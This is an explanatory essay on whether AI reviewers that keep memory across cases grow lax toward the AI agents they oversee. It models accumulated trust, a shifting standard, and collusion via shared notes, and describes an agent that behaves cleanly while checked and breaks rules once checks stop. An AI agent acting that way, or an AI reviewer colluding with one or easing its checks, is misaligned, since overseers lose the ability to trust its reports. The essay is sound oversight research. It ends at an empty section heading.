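# Persistent memory and repeated interaction in AI reviewers of AI agents

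## Why memory matters when one AI reviews another

An AI reviewer is a language model that approves, scores or flags the work or actions of another AI system, the reviewed agent. Companies use such reviewers to check code before it goes live, and researchers use them to grade answers and monitor agents that act with little human supervision. Most AI reviewers start each case with no memory of earlier ones, but some now keep notes between cases, which gives them something like a working history with the agents they check. Human supervisors who have worked with the same people for a long time can come to trust them too much, rely on their own past approvals and enforce rules less strictly. Researchers have only begun to test whether AI reviewers with memory do the same.

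Suppose a company has approved forty-nine pull requests from a coding agent, each a proposed change that needed approval before it could join the main code. The fiftieth changes how the program handles customers' passwords and leaves out a test that the team's rules require. Two AI reviewers read it. One gets only the change and the rules. The other also gets its own notes on the earlier forty-nine, where it recorded that the agent's work has been sound and that a missing test has twice turned out not to matter. If the first reviewer blocks the change and the second approves it, the notes made the difference. It is harder to tell whether they made the decision worse.

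The case is invented, but its setting is common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of AI-generated pull requests in popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, found that 58.77% of those that received any review had only AI agents as reviewers. Of all the pull requests, including those with no recorded review, 84.0% showed no trace of a human reviewer, though some maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment. Researchers know much less about how the reviewing agents behave. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly examined whether people accept the code that agents write.

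### How an AI reviewer reaches a verdict

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the simplest kind of review as *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*), where *J* is the reviewing model (often called the "judge" in this literature), *x* is the thing under review, *C* is any context supplied with it, such as a scoring guide or a reference answer, and *ŷ* is the verdict. Apart from what the model learned in training, only *x* and *C* can affect the verdict. Last month's approval can therefore sway today's verdict only if *x* or *C* contains some information about it.

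Newer reviewers run the code, search the web or open further files, in addition to reading the work. Each result goes into a running state that guides the next check, and the final state determines the verdict. Memory can enter as part of the starting state, or midway, when the reviewer looks up an old report. It can then affect which checks the reviewer runs and when it stops, as well as the verdict. For example, a reviewer that has come to rely on an agent's good record might never open the file that contains the fault.

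All of this happens inside the context window, which Anthropic's help page *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can reference while it generates a response, including the response itself. The page compares it to working memory. A stateless reviewer's context window contains only the current case. Persistent memory is text that the surrounding software saves after one episode (one complete piece of work, submitted and reviewed) and puts back into the context window in a later one. The model itself doesn't change. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this external memory from changes to a model's internal workings, and notes that external records are easier to inspect, correct and delete. It also distinguishes memory from a long context window, because memory involves decisions about what to keep, revise and discard.

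### Writing, storing and reading back

Those decisions form a loop. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes it with two equations, here in slightly simpler notation:

*a* = π(*x*, *R*(*M*, *x*), *g*)

*M*′ = *U*(*M*, *x*, *a*, *o*, *r*)

For a reviewer, *x* is the new submission, *M* the stored notes and *R* the step that picks out the relevant ones. The model π combines these with its goals *g* and produces an action *a*, the verdict. Then *U* updates the notes using the verdict, any feedback *o* and any reward signal *r*, so each verdict can affect later ones. Du warns that one bad entry can pollute the store for many steps. Reviewers seem especially vulnerable to this because they often get no feedback. If a wrongly approved change causes no visible trouble, it leaves the same note as a rightly approved one.

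The writing step can record a single event or combine several into a general statement. In Du's example, a user corrects an assistant's date format on three separate days, and the resulting memory is that the user prefers day before month. That generalization is harmless, but in the pull request case the same step could turn two approvals without a test into "tests are optional for this agent's small changes", a rule that nobody on the team made. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives some reason to worry about such generalizing. Its agents often benefited from individual past episodes but did not reliably turn them into stable lessons. On a stream of abstract puzzles, agents free to choose kept the raw episodes by default and did better than agents that had to condense them.

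Repeated summarizing also causes what Du calls summarization drift, in which each pass drops details that come up rarely. An instruction from the first day never to touch the live database directly may survive one summary but be gone by the third. In a reviewer's memory, uneventful approvals are common and near misses are rare, so summarizing alone could make an agent's record look cleaner than it was.

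The stored notes may sit in a plain text file, an ordinary database, or an index that finds records by similarity of meaning. You et al. describe systems that carry everything forward, systems that condense it first, and systems that fetch particular items when a case calls for them. For example, Anthropic's documentation says that its coding tool, Claude Code, loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of a saved memory file, whichever comes first, so a note's position in the file matters. Fetching by similarity can also bias the review. A reviewer facing a missing test would pull up earlier cases of missing tests, and if it approved those, it would have precedents for approving this one.

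An AI reviewer may update its memory after every step, when its notes outgrow their space, or only after a notable outcome, such as a failure. Fixed rules can control the memory, or the model can manage it itself. According to You and colleagues, most AI judges still keep only a short buffer within a single run and few carry experience across cases, though some commercial code reviewers already do.

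What a reviewer carries forward can be of quite different kinds:

- its own past verdicts ("approved change 31 without the test")
- facts about the work ("the payment service fails if two requests arrive together")
- a record of the agent ("this agent's last forty-nine changes were sound")

A single note can easily mix knowledge about a payment service with knowledge about the agent under review, which makes the effects of memory hard to study. Knowing the service might improve the reviewer's work while knowing the agent makes it worse, and a comparison of memory against no memory would show only the net result.

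### What happens to human overseers

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak used the effects of familiarity to help explain why American bank regulators went along with so much of what the banks wanted before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. He argued that the usual explanation, material self-interest, was incomplete because an industry can get similarly friendly policies by shaping how its regulators see the world, through shared understandings that nobody spells out. He called this cultural capture and described three channels for it. Regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they place in their own group (identity), look up to (status), or have in their social networks (relationships).

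He drew on experiments for each. Trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although the platoons were assigned at random. Players in a bargaining game offered more money to people who wore a star, supposedly awarded for doing well in a trivia quiz. A supermarket cashier's productivity depended on that of the cashiers directly behind her, who could watch her work, but not when their shifts hardly overlapped.

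The cashiers are the case most relevant to memory. According to Kwak, relationship pressure grows with how often two parties deal with each other and how well each can see what the other does. It is a relational channel, meaning that repeated dealings with the same party change an overseer's judgment of it. Identity and status can influence a reviewer without any shared history. An AI reviewer might favour an agent's work on first encounter because the agent runs on the same underlying model or carries a famous company's name, and removing the reviewer's memory would not prevent either bias.

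In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that his theory is hard to prove because regulators always have several possible reasons for their beliefs. AI reviewers are easier to study in this respect because a researcher can give the same model the same case with and without its history, which nobody can do with a bank examiner.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described another way standards slip, one that doesn't require personal ties. In normalized deviance, people come to accept a violation that is repeated without visible harm. She developed the idea from NASA's decisions to keep flying the space shuttle with a known flaw before the loss of Challenger in 1986. In *System Effects*, she traces it to the way warnings arrive. Some are mixed, with a bad result followed by a good one, so people conclude that they have fixed the problem. Some are weak, because the circumstances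 look too unusual to recur. Others come so often that they start to look like normal operation. Every uneventful outcome strengthens the belief that the flaw is tolerable, and people use the last accepted decision as the starting point for the next.

Vaughan expected to find misconduct, but the records showed an organization that consistently followed its own decision-making structure, as she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Her account is easier to apply to machines than Kwak's, because a language model has no colleagues to disappoint or career to protect. The process she describes needs only a record of past decisions and a habit of comparing each new decision with them, so it could in principle run on stored text.

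### Why a stateless reviewer looks exempt

A stateless reviewer keeps no record of earlier exceptions, so it judges a missing test in the fiftieth change against the written rule, just as it would in the first.

K. Eric Drexler made a related argument about the danger that AI systems might collude against their users. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent. His 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restated the report's argument about collusion. Collusion is easier, he argued, when there are few actors, when they resemble each other (in their histories and objectives, for instance), when they communicate freely, and when they make repeated decisions that others can observe. It is harder when many diverse systems communicate through narrow channels and make one-off decisions. Developers have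 ordinary engineering reasons to prefer the second arrangement. They can have separate systems propose, carry out and oversee a plan, keep each task bounded, and apply a fixed model to one problem after another, which results in what Drexler calls "history-blind, single-move decisions".

Persistent memory removes part of this protection by turning one-off decisions into repeated ones and giving the reviewer and the reviewed agent a shared past. The other safeguards can stay in place, so memory on its own does not make collusion likely. Drexler's argument also does not guarantee that systems without memory will avoid collusion. He set out to show that people can build arrangements that resist it, but many real arrangements may still fail to, and copies of one model might make matching choices without having dealt with each other. His argument also concerns deliberate cooperation. A reviewer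 could grow lax without any strategy, through consistency pressure, which is a model's tendency to stick to what it has already said or done earlier in its context.

A stateless reviewer can also learn about past decisions in other ways. If the agent mentions in its description of the fiftieth change that the team accepted the same shortcut last week, that precedent is now in the reviewer's context window.

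### Three suspected effects, and how to recognize them

Accumulated trust is lighter scrutiny of an agent because of its past record. An experimenter can test for it by planting a fault in a submission and changing only the record that comes with it. Fewer checks after a good record would not by themselves show a failing, since the record is real evidence and checking costs money. It would be worrying if the reviewer missed serious faults that the same model catches when it has no history. It would be more worrying if the record had little to do with the case, since forty-nine good edits to the help pages, for example, are weak evidence about a change to password handling.

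Anchoring is the pull of an earlier score or verdict on a later one, whatever the merits of the present case. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) isolates this effect by having a judge grade an answer from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark, under two conditions. In one, the judge sees only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. In the other, it also sees a score supposedly from an earlier evaluation, which the experimenters drew at random. A random score contains no information about the answer, so a judge that moves towards it is making a mistake. However, all the random scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment doesn't show whether earlier approvals would also sway a judge, as they might sway the reviewer with forty-nine approvals behind it. Testing that would require earlier scores above the mark.

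An AI reviewer's gradual acceptance of deviation, similar to what Vaughan described in people, can only be seen over a sequence of submissions. Suppose an agent breaks a rule slightly, then a little more each time, with no visible harm. An experimenter can show the last and worst violation, along with the written rule, to three copies of the reviewer: one that reviewed the earlier violations, one that has seen only clean work, and one with no memory. If only the first copy approves the violation, its standard has shifted. Putting a different agent's name on the final submission would help distinguish a shifted standard from accumulated trust in the original agent, because a shifted standard should also apply to an agent the reviewer hasn't seen before.

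These mechanisms need not make a reviewer more lenient. A reviewer that remembers rejecting an agent's early work may mark down its later, better work, and a low earlier score can pull later scores down. Memory may also make the reviewer more accurate. An earlier survey, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), recommends it for consistent judgment and for reusing earlier results. Du cites a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, on which agents with active memory completed over 80%, compared with about 45% for agents with only a long context window. Those agents were doing tasks rather than reviewing them, but the advantage could well carry over to reviewers. For example, a reviewer with notes on a bug it caught in change twelve has a head start in spotting that bug if change fifty brings it back. An experiment that plants only new kinds of fault would not measure this benefit.

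## What theory predicts of a reviewer that remembers

A reviewer with a long record to consult might check less because the record is evidence of good work, or because it gains something from being lenient. Its standard might move a little with each exception it accepts. Or having any history at all might shift its verdicts by a fixed amount, regardless of the history's length. Each possibility can be described by a simple model, and the models differ on when leniency appears, how large it gets and whether it is a mistake.

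### Trust as an estimate

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats trust as reduced monitoring of what someone does. An observer can measure this without knowing the truster's state of mind, so the definition is easy to apply to a language model. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) studies players in a repeated game who trust in this sense. They check their partner's move every round until they have seen a set number of cooperative rounds, then check only with some probability. This saves them effort, and checking is likely to take more effort when the partner is an AI system, because people can't easily see what such systems do.

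The right number of rounds depends on what a check costs, what a missed violation costs and how likely a violation is. The reviewer doesn't know the last of these, but it can estimate it from the record. Suppose that the agent breaks the rules in a fixed share *p* of episodes, at random, and that at the start every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. (Statisticians call this a uniform Beta prior.) The chance of *n* clean episodes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each clean episode takes weight away from the high values of *p*. After *n* of them the weight on each value is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average of *p* under those weights is

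estimated chance of a violation next time = 1/(*n* + 2)

The estimate is 1/2 before the first episode, 1/12 after ten clean ones and 1/50 after forty-eight.

Suppose a deep check, which opens every file and runs every test, takes effort worth 20 units, and a missed violation does 1,000 units of harm. If the check always finds a violation when there is one, it is worth running as long as 1,000/(*n* + 2) is more than 20. The two sides are equal at *n* = 48, and above that the reviewer expects to lose less by skipping the check. For the coding agent with forty-nine good changes, the expected loss from skipping the check on the fiftieth is 1,000/51, or about 19.6, so on these numbers the reviewer would be right to skip it.

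The stopping point depends heavily on the assumed numbers, though. If the fiftieth change touches customers' passwords and missing a violation there would mean a loss of 100,000, deep checks should continue for 4,998 clean episodes. A single known violation raises the estimate to 2/(*n* + 2) and moves the stopping point from 48 episodes to 98. The result also depends on the pessimistic starting assumption that an unknown agent's first submission has a one-half chance of containing a violation. A reviewer that started at one in a hundred would expect to lose only 10 by skipping the check and would never do one.

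The *n* in the formula also counts only episodes that the reviewer has checked. Once it stops checking, further approvals add no evidence, but *n* would keep growing if the memory stored checked and unchecked episodes alike as "approved". After fifty unchecked approvals, the reviewer would put the chance of a violation at 1/100 based on only forty-eight real observations.

The reviewer should arguably check for longer than the formula gives. The formula counts only the protection a check provides in one episode, but what the reviewer learns from it is also useful in later episodes. If the reviewer expects to deal with the agent for a long time, it should continue somewhat past the forty-eighth.

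### An agent that waits

All of this assumes an agent with a fixed violation rate, such as one that makes a careless mistake now and then. The estimate is wrong for an agent that behaves well while the reviewer is checking and breaks the rules once the checks stop, because that agent has a perfect record up to the first unchecked episode.

Suppose the reviewer initially assigns a 1% chance that the agent is waiting in this way, and otherwise assumes a fixed but unknown rate as before. A waiting agent is certain to produce forty-eight clean episodes, while a fixed-rate agent does so with probability 1/49, averaged over all the rates it might have. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agent is waiting after forty-eight clean episodes is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99/49), or about 33%. The expected loss from skipping the next check is then about 344 units, seventeen times the cost of the check.

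That steep rise comes partly from the pessimistic starting assumption that many agents are sloppy, which the clean record then rules out. If the only alternative to a waiting agent were a flawless one, both would produce the same record, and the chance would stay at 1% however many clean episodes the reviewer saw. Whether to check would then depend entirely on the reviewer's initial suspicion.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, help explain why an agent might choose to wait. Their example is a chain store that faces possible competitors in one market after another. If a competitor enters, the store either starts a costly price war or shares the market. Reinhard Selten had shown that a fully rational store would never fight. In the last market it has nobody left to deter, so it shares. Everyone can foresee this, so a fight in the second-last market wouldn't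 deter anyone either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market.

Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the store is of a "strong" type that prefers to fight. An ordinary store then gains by imitating the strong one. When a competitor would lose as much from a price war as it would gain from sharing the market, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of facing a strong store keeps competitors out as long as more than ten markets remain. Near the end, the ordinary store sometimes shares the market instead of fighting, and the first time it does, it permanently loses its reputation for being strong.

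An agent that would like to break the rules is in a similar position to the ordinary store, except that it does clean work instead of fighting price wars. While many episodes remain, it does best to behave exactly like a trustworthy agent. Competitors in the model learn nothing during this stretch, because both types of store would fight. If they start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the store is strong, they still think so many markets later. A reviewer using the 1/(*n* + 2) rule over the same stretch would trust the agent more after every episode.

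In a variant of the model, an impatient store, one that cares little enough about the future, gives way at the first challenge. If agents behave the same way, a long clean record screens out the impatient violators and leaves the patient ones, who are probably more dangerous. Their violations should come when they have little left to lose, such as near the end of a project, or when a single change is worth more to them than their reputation.

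But memory also helps deter violations. The ordinary store restrains itself only because later competitors can see what it did, and an agent that might break the rules has no such reason to behave if its reviewer is stateless. The chain-store result is the same whether one competitor keeps coming back or a series of different ones appears, provided that each sees the earlier moves. A log that several reviewers share should therefore deter an agent as effectively as one reviewer's memory does.

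Occasional random checks would also help, since the agent can't tell which episodes will be checked. If the agent gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 90 from a detected one, a one-in-ten chance of a check reduces its expected gain to zero.

### Supervisors who keep quiet

The trusting reviewer aims to catch violations and at worst misjudges the risk. Economists have also modelled supervisors who know about a violation but have a reason not to report it.

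Say that a supervisor gets a benefit *b* in every round in which it is lenient, and a one-time reward *r* if it reports the violation, after which the benefits stop. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next round compared with the present one. Permanent silence is worth *b* + *bd* + *bd*² and so on, which adds up to *b*/(1 − *d*). Silence therefore holds if

*b*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *r*

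With *b* = 1 and *r* = 5, *d* must reach 0.8. If *d* is the chance that the two parties meet again, this means an expected five meetings, counting the present one. A supervisor who will never see the agent again has a *d* of 0, compares 1 with 5, and reports. The condition doesn't include the length of the shared past. The supervisor stays quiet because of the expected future meetings, and the past matters because it shows each side whether the other has kept its part of the bargain.

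Jean Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied this problem in organizations with three levels: a principal at the top, a supervisor, and an agent who does the work. In one of his examples, a production engineer inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. If the principal can observe every payment, a fixed wage is enough to keep the engineer honest, because he gains nothing by lying. The problem arises when the worker can reward the engineer in ways the principal can't see. In the extreme case, where the principal observes only delivery, the engineer's reports become worthless and there is no point in employing him.

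These hidden rewards are usually not money, because payments would be too easy to discover. A foreman who covers for his workers gets a calmer workshop, and a civil servant who deals with a defence contractor may later get a job there. Courts can't enforce such a bargain, but repeated dealings can, and Tirole concluded that this gets easier the longer the relationship lasts. The agent can also readily tell whether the supervisor is keeping the bargain, because he knows how hard he really worked, while the principal would need a long time to find out.

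Tirole suggests, among other things, making supervisors switch agents fairly often. He also mentions the anonymous reviewing of journal articles, where author and referee in effect meet only once. A stateless AI reviewer goes further, since it can't recognize an author whose work it has reviewed before. Tirole also sees a benefit in long relationships, which give the people at the top better information about how the work is going.

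Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, applied similar reasoning to how public agencies age. In his model, an interest group captures a regulator (wins it over to the group's side) through repeated interaction. The long-run outcome depends on how patient the regulator, the firm and their political principal are, and on what each knows. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, describe his aim as explaining why regulation becomes less efficient over time. An AI reviewer that followed this pattern would start out strict and become more lenient the longer it dealt with the same agent.

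De Chiara and Schwarz's own model is closer to the situation of an AI reviewer, because each inspector serves for only one period. The inspected firm is the only party that lasts, and it can offer a lenient inspector a well-paid job afterwards. Everyone can see whom it hires, so later inspectors learn that the firm rewards leniency, without any explicit deal. The firm's promise is credible only if it cares enough about the future. With the model's illustrative values, it must give the next period a weight of at least about 0.23.

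Secret bribes don't work in this model, because a new inspector can't know whether the firm paid the last one. But they may work if each inspector can leave a message for the next. A language model that starts afresh and reads its predecessor's notes is in much the same position. It could collude even if it isn't one continuous character with loyalties, as long as the notes record how the agent treated earlier reviewers. De Chiara and Schwarz add that, for this to work, the principal must be unable to read the messages, or at least to verify them. A company can usually read its reviewer's notes, which should make collusion hard to sustain, provided somebody does read them.

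### What could an AI reviewer gain?

An AI reviewer has no salary or career prospects, so it is rather like Tirole's engineer on a fixed wage. If *b* is zero, staying silent never benefits the reviewer, however long the relationship lasts. For the collusion model to apply, something else has to take the place of *b*.

One benefit a reviewer might get from the agent it reviews is saved effort. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes a regulator whose principal gives it a sum *m* to spend on finding out about a firm's costs. The firm offers the regulator less accurate information for free. The regulator passes this on and keeps all of *m*, and the firm benefits because its costs are known less precisely. Neither side has promised or threatened anything.

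Agrell and Gautier give the example of a 1974 rule on vinyl chloride from the US workplace safety agency. The agency relied on industry consultants, who estimated that compliance would cost about $1 billion. It actually cost between $228 million and $278 million.

An AI reviewer that accepts the agent's own summary of its tests, instead of running them, saves effort in the same way. The saving could influence its behaviour if its training rewarded short runs or its operator gave it a tight budget. However, the saving is available from the first episode, so a stateless reviewer could be just as prone to soft capture. Memory would make soft capture worse if the reviewer skipped the tests more readily after reading a note that the agent's summaries had always been accurate, but the cause would again be accumulated trust, not a bargain.

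Agents that review each other could have more to trade. If two coding agents check each other's changes, approving the other's work might lead it to approve theirs in return, and a model whose training rewarded finished tasks might act as though that approval were valuable. Copies of one model might also agree without trading approvals, though shared notes could help them coordinate.

It is just as hard to say what *d* would be. A model that handles only one episode gains nothing from later favours unless it counts benefits to later runs as its own. Persistent memory can give a later run a record of what an earlier one did, but it doesn't give the earlier run a reason to value those later benefits. Some simulations have also found that memory lowers cooperation. The collusion model therefore gives little reason to expect trouble from an ordinary code reviewer with no stake in the agent's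 success. Leniency is more likely to come from something that requires no motive.

### A standard that moves

Vaughan's account of the space shuttle, in which each accepted decision became the starting point for the next, translates into a very small model. Let *s* be the distance between the written rule and the norm that the reviewer actually applies. It starts at zero. Each submission goes *m* units beyond the current norm, the reviewer accepts it, and the norm moves by a fraction *w* of that departure:

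new *s* = *s* + *wm*

With *w* = 0.2 and *m* = 1, the norm moves 0.2 units per episode, or 10 units in fifty episodes. The fiftieth submission is 10.8 units outside the written rule but only one unit beyond the reviewer's norm by then. A stateless reviewer with the same one-unit tolerance would accept the first submission and reject the second, which is 1.2 units outside the rule.

This model involves no estimate of risk and no reward. The reviewer notices the departure but considers it acceptable. A clean record has no effect on the norm, so the forty-nine sound changes that justified lighter checks in the trust model would not shift it.

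The norm slides without limit only if the agent's violations keep growing. If every submission breaks the rule by one unit, the norm moves to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, and levels off at 1. The reviewer then treats a one-unit violation as normal, but a worse one would still stand out. The escalation need not be deliberate, because a coding agent that imitates the code already in the project will start each new change from whatever the reviewer last let through.

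Rereading the rule should limit the drift. Suppose that in each episode the reviewer also moves back towards the written text by a tenth of the distance it has drifted. The norm then settles at 2 units, where a tenth of *s* equals 0.2. A reviewer with the rule in its context window might behave like this. One that works mainly from a summary of its own past decisions has less to correct its drift.

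The value of *w* probably depends on how the reviewer's memory works. No law of language models fixes it, and it could well be zero. Retrieving similar past cases should raise *w*, while condensing exceptions into a general rule would move the norm in one jump instead of the small steps the theoretical model assumes.

### A shift that does not grow

The fourth model has no dynamics at all:

score with a history = score without one + *k*

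Here *k* is the same whether the history contains one episode or fifty. For instance, a single earlier verdict might be enough to anchor the next one, or a model might grade more gently whenever the text suggests an ongoing working relationship. *k* could just as well be negative, which would make the reviewer harsher.

The harm is limited. If a judge grades from 0 to 5 with a pass mark of 4.0, and *k* is 0.3, work that deserves between 3.7 and 4.0 passes when it shouldn't, but work that deserves 3.5 still fails. This is as true in the fiftieth episode as in the second. A company that knew *k* could cancel the effect by raising the pass mark to 4.3 for reviews with a history.

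It could also find that value quickly, which isn't true of the other kinds of leniency. A trial of five episodes would show all of a one-off shift, but only a tenth of how far the moving standard shifts in fifty episodes. It would completely miss the end of deep checks, which with the example's numbers comes only after the forty-eighth episode. A reviewer could therefore pass a short trial and still become lax later. Whether this is a serious concern depends on how the effect varies with the length of the history, which researchers have measured in judges that see their own earlier verdicts.

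### Telling the four apart

An experimenter can separate the models by changing one thing at a time in an otherwise identical case.

| | A longer history | A different agent's name on the work | Notice that this is the last episode | A higher cost for a missed violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational trust | Deep checks stop once the clean record is long enough | Deep checks resume | No change, unless the reviewer suspects that the agent is waiting | Deep checks resume |
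| Collusion | Little change, unless it suggests a long future | Silence ends, unless the newcomer also rewards it | Silence ends | No change, unless reporting also brings more |
| Moving standard | Leniency grows with each accepted departure | No change | No change | No change |
| One-off shift | Full effect from the first entry | No change, if any history will trigger it | No change | No change |

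The notice about the final episode needs a control, because a language model may react to the wording itself. A second group could get an equally prominent sentence with no information about the future.

The reviewer's log of its own steps can be as informative as its verdict. If trust has accumulated, the reviewer probably never opened the file that contains the fault. If its standard has moved, the log should show that it opened the file, noticed the missing test and judged the omission acceptable. A one-off shift would change the score but leave the checks and findings much the same.

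Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a supervisor who colludes by misreporting what he found from one who colludes by agreeing beforehand not to look. In the log, misreporting would appear as a fault that the reviewer found but left out of its report. An agreement not to look would appear as an unopened file, as trust would, so the experimenter would need the last-episode notice to tell collusion from trust.

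An experiment has to vary the record's contents separately from its length. Comparing a clean history with one of growing violations can expose a shifted standard, but both records should be the same length, say fifty episodes. A third record, with a single clean episode, would test for a one-off shift. If all three records made the reviewer more lenient than it is with no record, and by the same amount, a one-off shift would be the most likely explanation.

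## Field studies of human inspectors, auditors and engineers

Researchers who study human inspectors mostly have to rely on records of who inspected which site, whether they had been there before, and what they reported. These records show how much difference familiarity makes in practice, but the reasons are harder to establish. An inspector who goes easy on a familiar plant may like the manager, hope for a job there, be tired, know from experience where the real dangers lie, or repeat what she decided last time. Only some of these causes could apply to a language model. It doesn't get tired in any bodily sense, for example, but it can learn about a site from stored notes and copy its earlier decisions.

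### Inspectors who go back

Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from factories abroad often hire auditors to check that the factories follow rules on things such as working hours, child labour and fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. When the audit team included someone who had audited the factory before, it reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5.

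The analysis compares each factory with itself, so differences between good and bad factories can't explain the gap. It also accounts for how factories tend to improve once auditors start visiting. Auditors found nearly one violation fewer on a factory's second audit than on its first, which is about three times the effect of a returning auditor. In a simple comparison of first and return visits, most of that improvement would have looked like leniency. The firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending familiar auditors to factories already doing better.

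The familiarity effect is small compared with some others in the same data. Audits paid for by the factory or its agent found 8% fewer violations than audits paid for by the brand. Each extra training course taken by the team's best-trained member added about 0.14 to the number of violations found, so two courses would roughly cancel the familiarity effect. Longer service at the auditing firm also raised the number, but by less with each additional year. General experience seems to help auditors find problems, but they tend to find fewer at factories they already know.

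Short and colleagues could not identify the reason. They suggest that returning auditors may become too friendly with managers, or may concentrate on the areas where they found problems last time and overlook new problems. An AI reviewer could easily do the latter, which would make it less accurate even if it did not favor the agent. For example, if its notes mention two missing tests, it may look carefully for missing tests and pay less attention to a new kind of fault.

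A returning auditor might also report fewer violations for the innocent reason that she has learned which ones are trivial, and nobody knows how many violations each factory really had. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, avoided this problem by taking seven years of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants and checking whether the plants later had to recall products. Ball told the trade magazine Cutting Tool Engineering (*UI study*) that recalls are a more objective measure because they are hard to manipulate.

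Inspection results predicted later recalls well on an investigator's first visit to a plant, but became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning. Compared with the first visit, the hazard of a recall (roughly, the chance of one in the next short stretch of time) was 21% higher on the second visit and 57% higher on the third. The 57% figure is less certain because only 171 of the 4,767 inspections were third visits. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), Ball interpreted the findings as a sign that inspectors may become complacent.

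The study's online appendix complicates that interpretation. In about 73% of repeat visits, the investigator had also done the plant's previous inspection. In the rest, a colleague had inspected the plant in between. Ball and colleagues estimated the effects of these two kinds of visit separately. Their coefficients imply that each additional back-to-back visit raised the recall hazard by about 22%, while each return after a colleague's visit lowered it by about 40%. If friendship with the plant's managers caused the problem, a colleague's visit should not have reversed it. Perhaps investigators who return after a break benefit from already knowing the plant, while the colleague's visit keeps everyone alert. Or the FDA may send the same investigator straight back to plants that are already in trouble. The model adjusts for recent recalls and inspection type, but it may not capture everything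 the agency knew.

The appendix also shows that familiar investigators took official action, the most serious outcome, about as often as others did, so by that measure they were no more lenient. But if the plants they visited were getting worse, the same rate of official action would mean that they were missing or tolerating more problems. A company that tracked only how often its AI reviewer rejects changes could miss this kind of decline, because the rejection rate can stay the same while the rejections become less accurate.

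Siemsen suggested in Cutting Tool Engineering that it may be the plant that changes, relaxing its standards once its managers know the investigator. Reviewed agents with memories of their own could similarly learn what a reviewer never checks and stop taking care over it. Giving the reviewer no memory wouldn't prevent this, and might even make the reviewer easier to predict, since it would approach every case in the same way.

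### Auditors and last year's file

Accountants have long argued about whether a company's auditors should change regularly. In the United States, the lead partner on a public company's audit must hand over to someone else after five years, although the audit firm can stay. Supporters of rotation think a new partner will question things the old one had stopped noticing. Opponents reply that new partners miss more because they don't yet understand the business, and that managers can more easily mislead someone who has never seen the previous years' figures.

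Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, tested both ideas with confidential data from the US audit regulator. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the published version covers 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 compulsory partner changes between 2008 and 2014. Gipper and colleagues found no evidence that audit quality falls, on average, the longer a partner stays with a client, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improves it.

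After a compulsory change of partner, audit hours rose and fees fell, and both trends reversed over the new partner's term. The extra hours may have gone into learning the client's business. The later fall in hours could reflect growing efficiency or complacency, but efficiency seems more likely because audit quality did not decline. The trust model in the previous section would predict the same pattern for a supervisor who checks less because there is less left to find out.

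The evidence also gives opponents of rotation some support. Audit firms have the new partner shadow the old one before the handover, which suggests that knowledge of the client matters. Changes of audit firm and early changes of partner, which leave less room for such preparation, were more disruptive than compulsory rotations and more likely to affect quality. So the lack of problems under planned rotation doesn't show that companies could change auditors at any time without harm.

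It also does not show that very long relationships are safe. Because of the five-year limit, the data include few, if any, partners with ten or fifteen years on the same client. The partners also knew that a successor would soon look through their work, which may have kept them careful. An FDA investigator who expects to do the next inspection too has less reason to worry about a colleague's opinion.

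Changing the partner may also have made little difference because the next year's team normally starts from the previous team's working papers, the files in which auditors record what they tested, what evidence they found and what they concluded. This saves a lot of time, but it can anchor the new audit on the old one. Suppose last year's team accepted a company's estimate that 2% of its customers would never pay their bills. This year the evidence points to 5%, and the company proposes 3%. A team that starts from last year's figure may find 3% cautious because the estimate has risen by half, whereas a team that started from this year's evidence would see that it is too low.

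The files can also influence where auditors look. If last year's team found nothing in the overseas warehouse, this year's team may test fewer items there, and its files will again show no problems. The next team then has two clean years to rely on, although the second involved less checking. The same thing happens to a reviewer that logs unchecked approvals alongside checked ones.

A new audit partner inherits the working papers. If the old and new partners both rely on the same file, any anchoring affects them equally, so comparing them won't reveal it. To measure anchoring, a researcher would need to give similar teams the same accounts, some with last year's papers and some without. Comparing partners does test the effect of friendship with the client, which a new partner hasn't had time to develop, and the results suggest that friendship makes little difference within five years.

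Of the human arrangements discussed here, the working papers are probably the closest to an AI reviewer's persistent memory. If a model is lenient because of its notes, replacing it with another model that reads the same notes may not help.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

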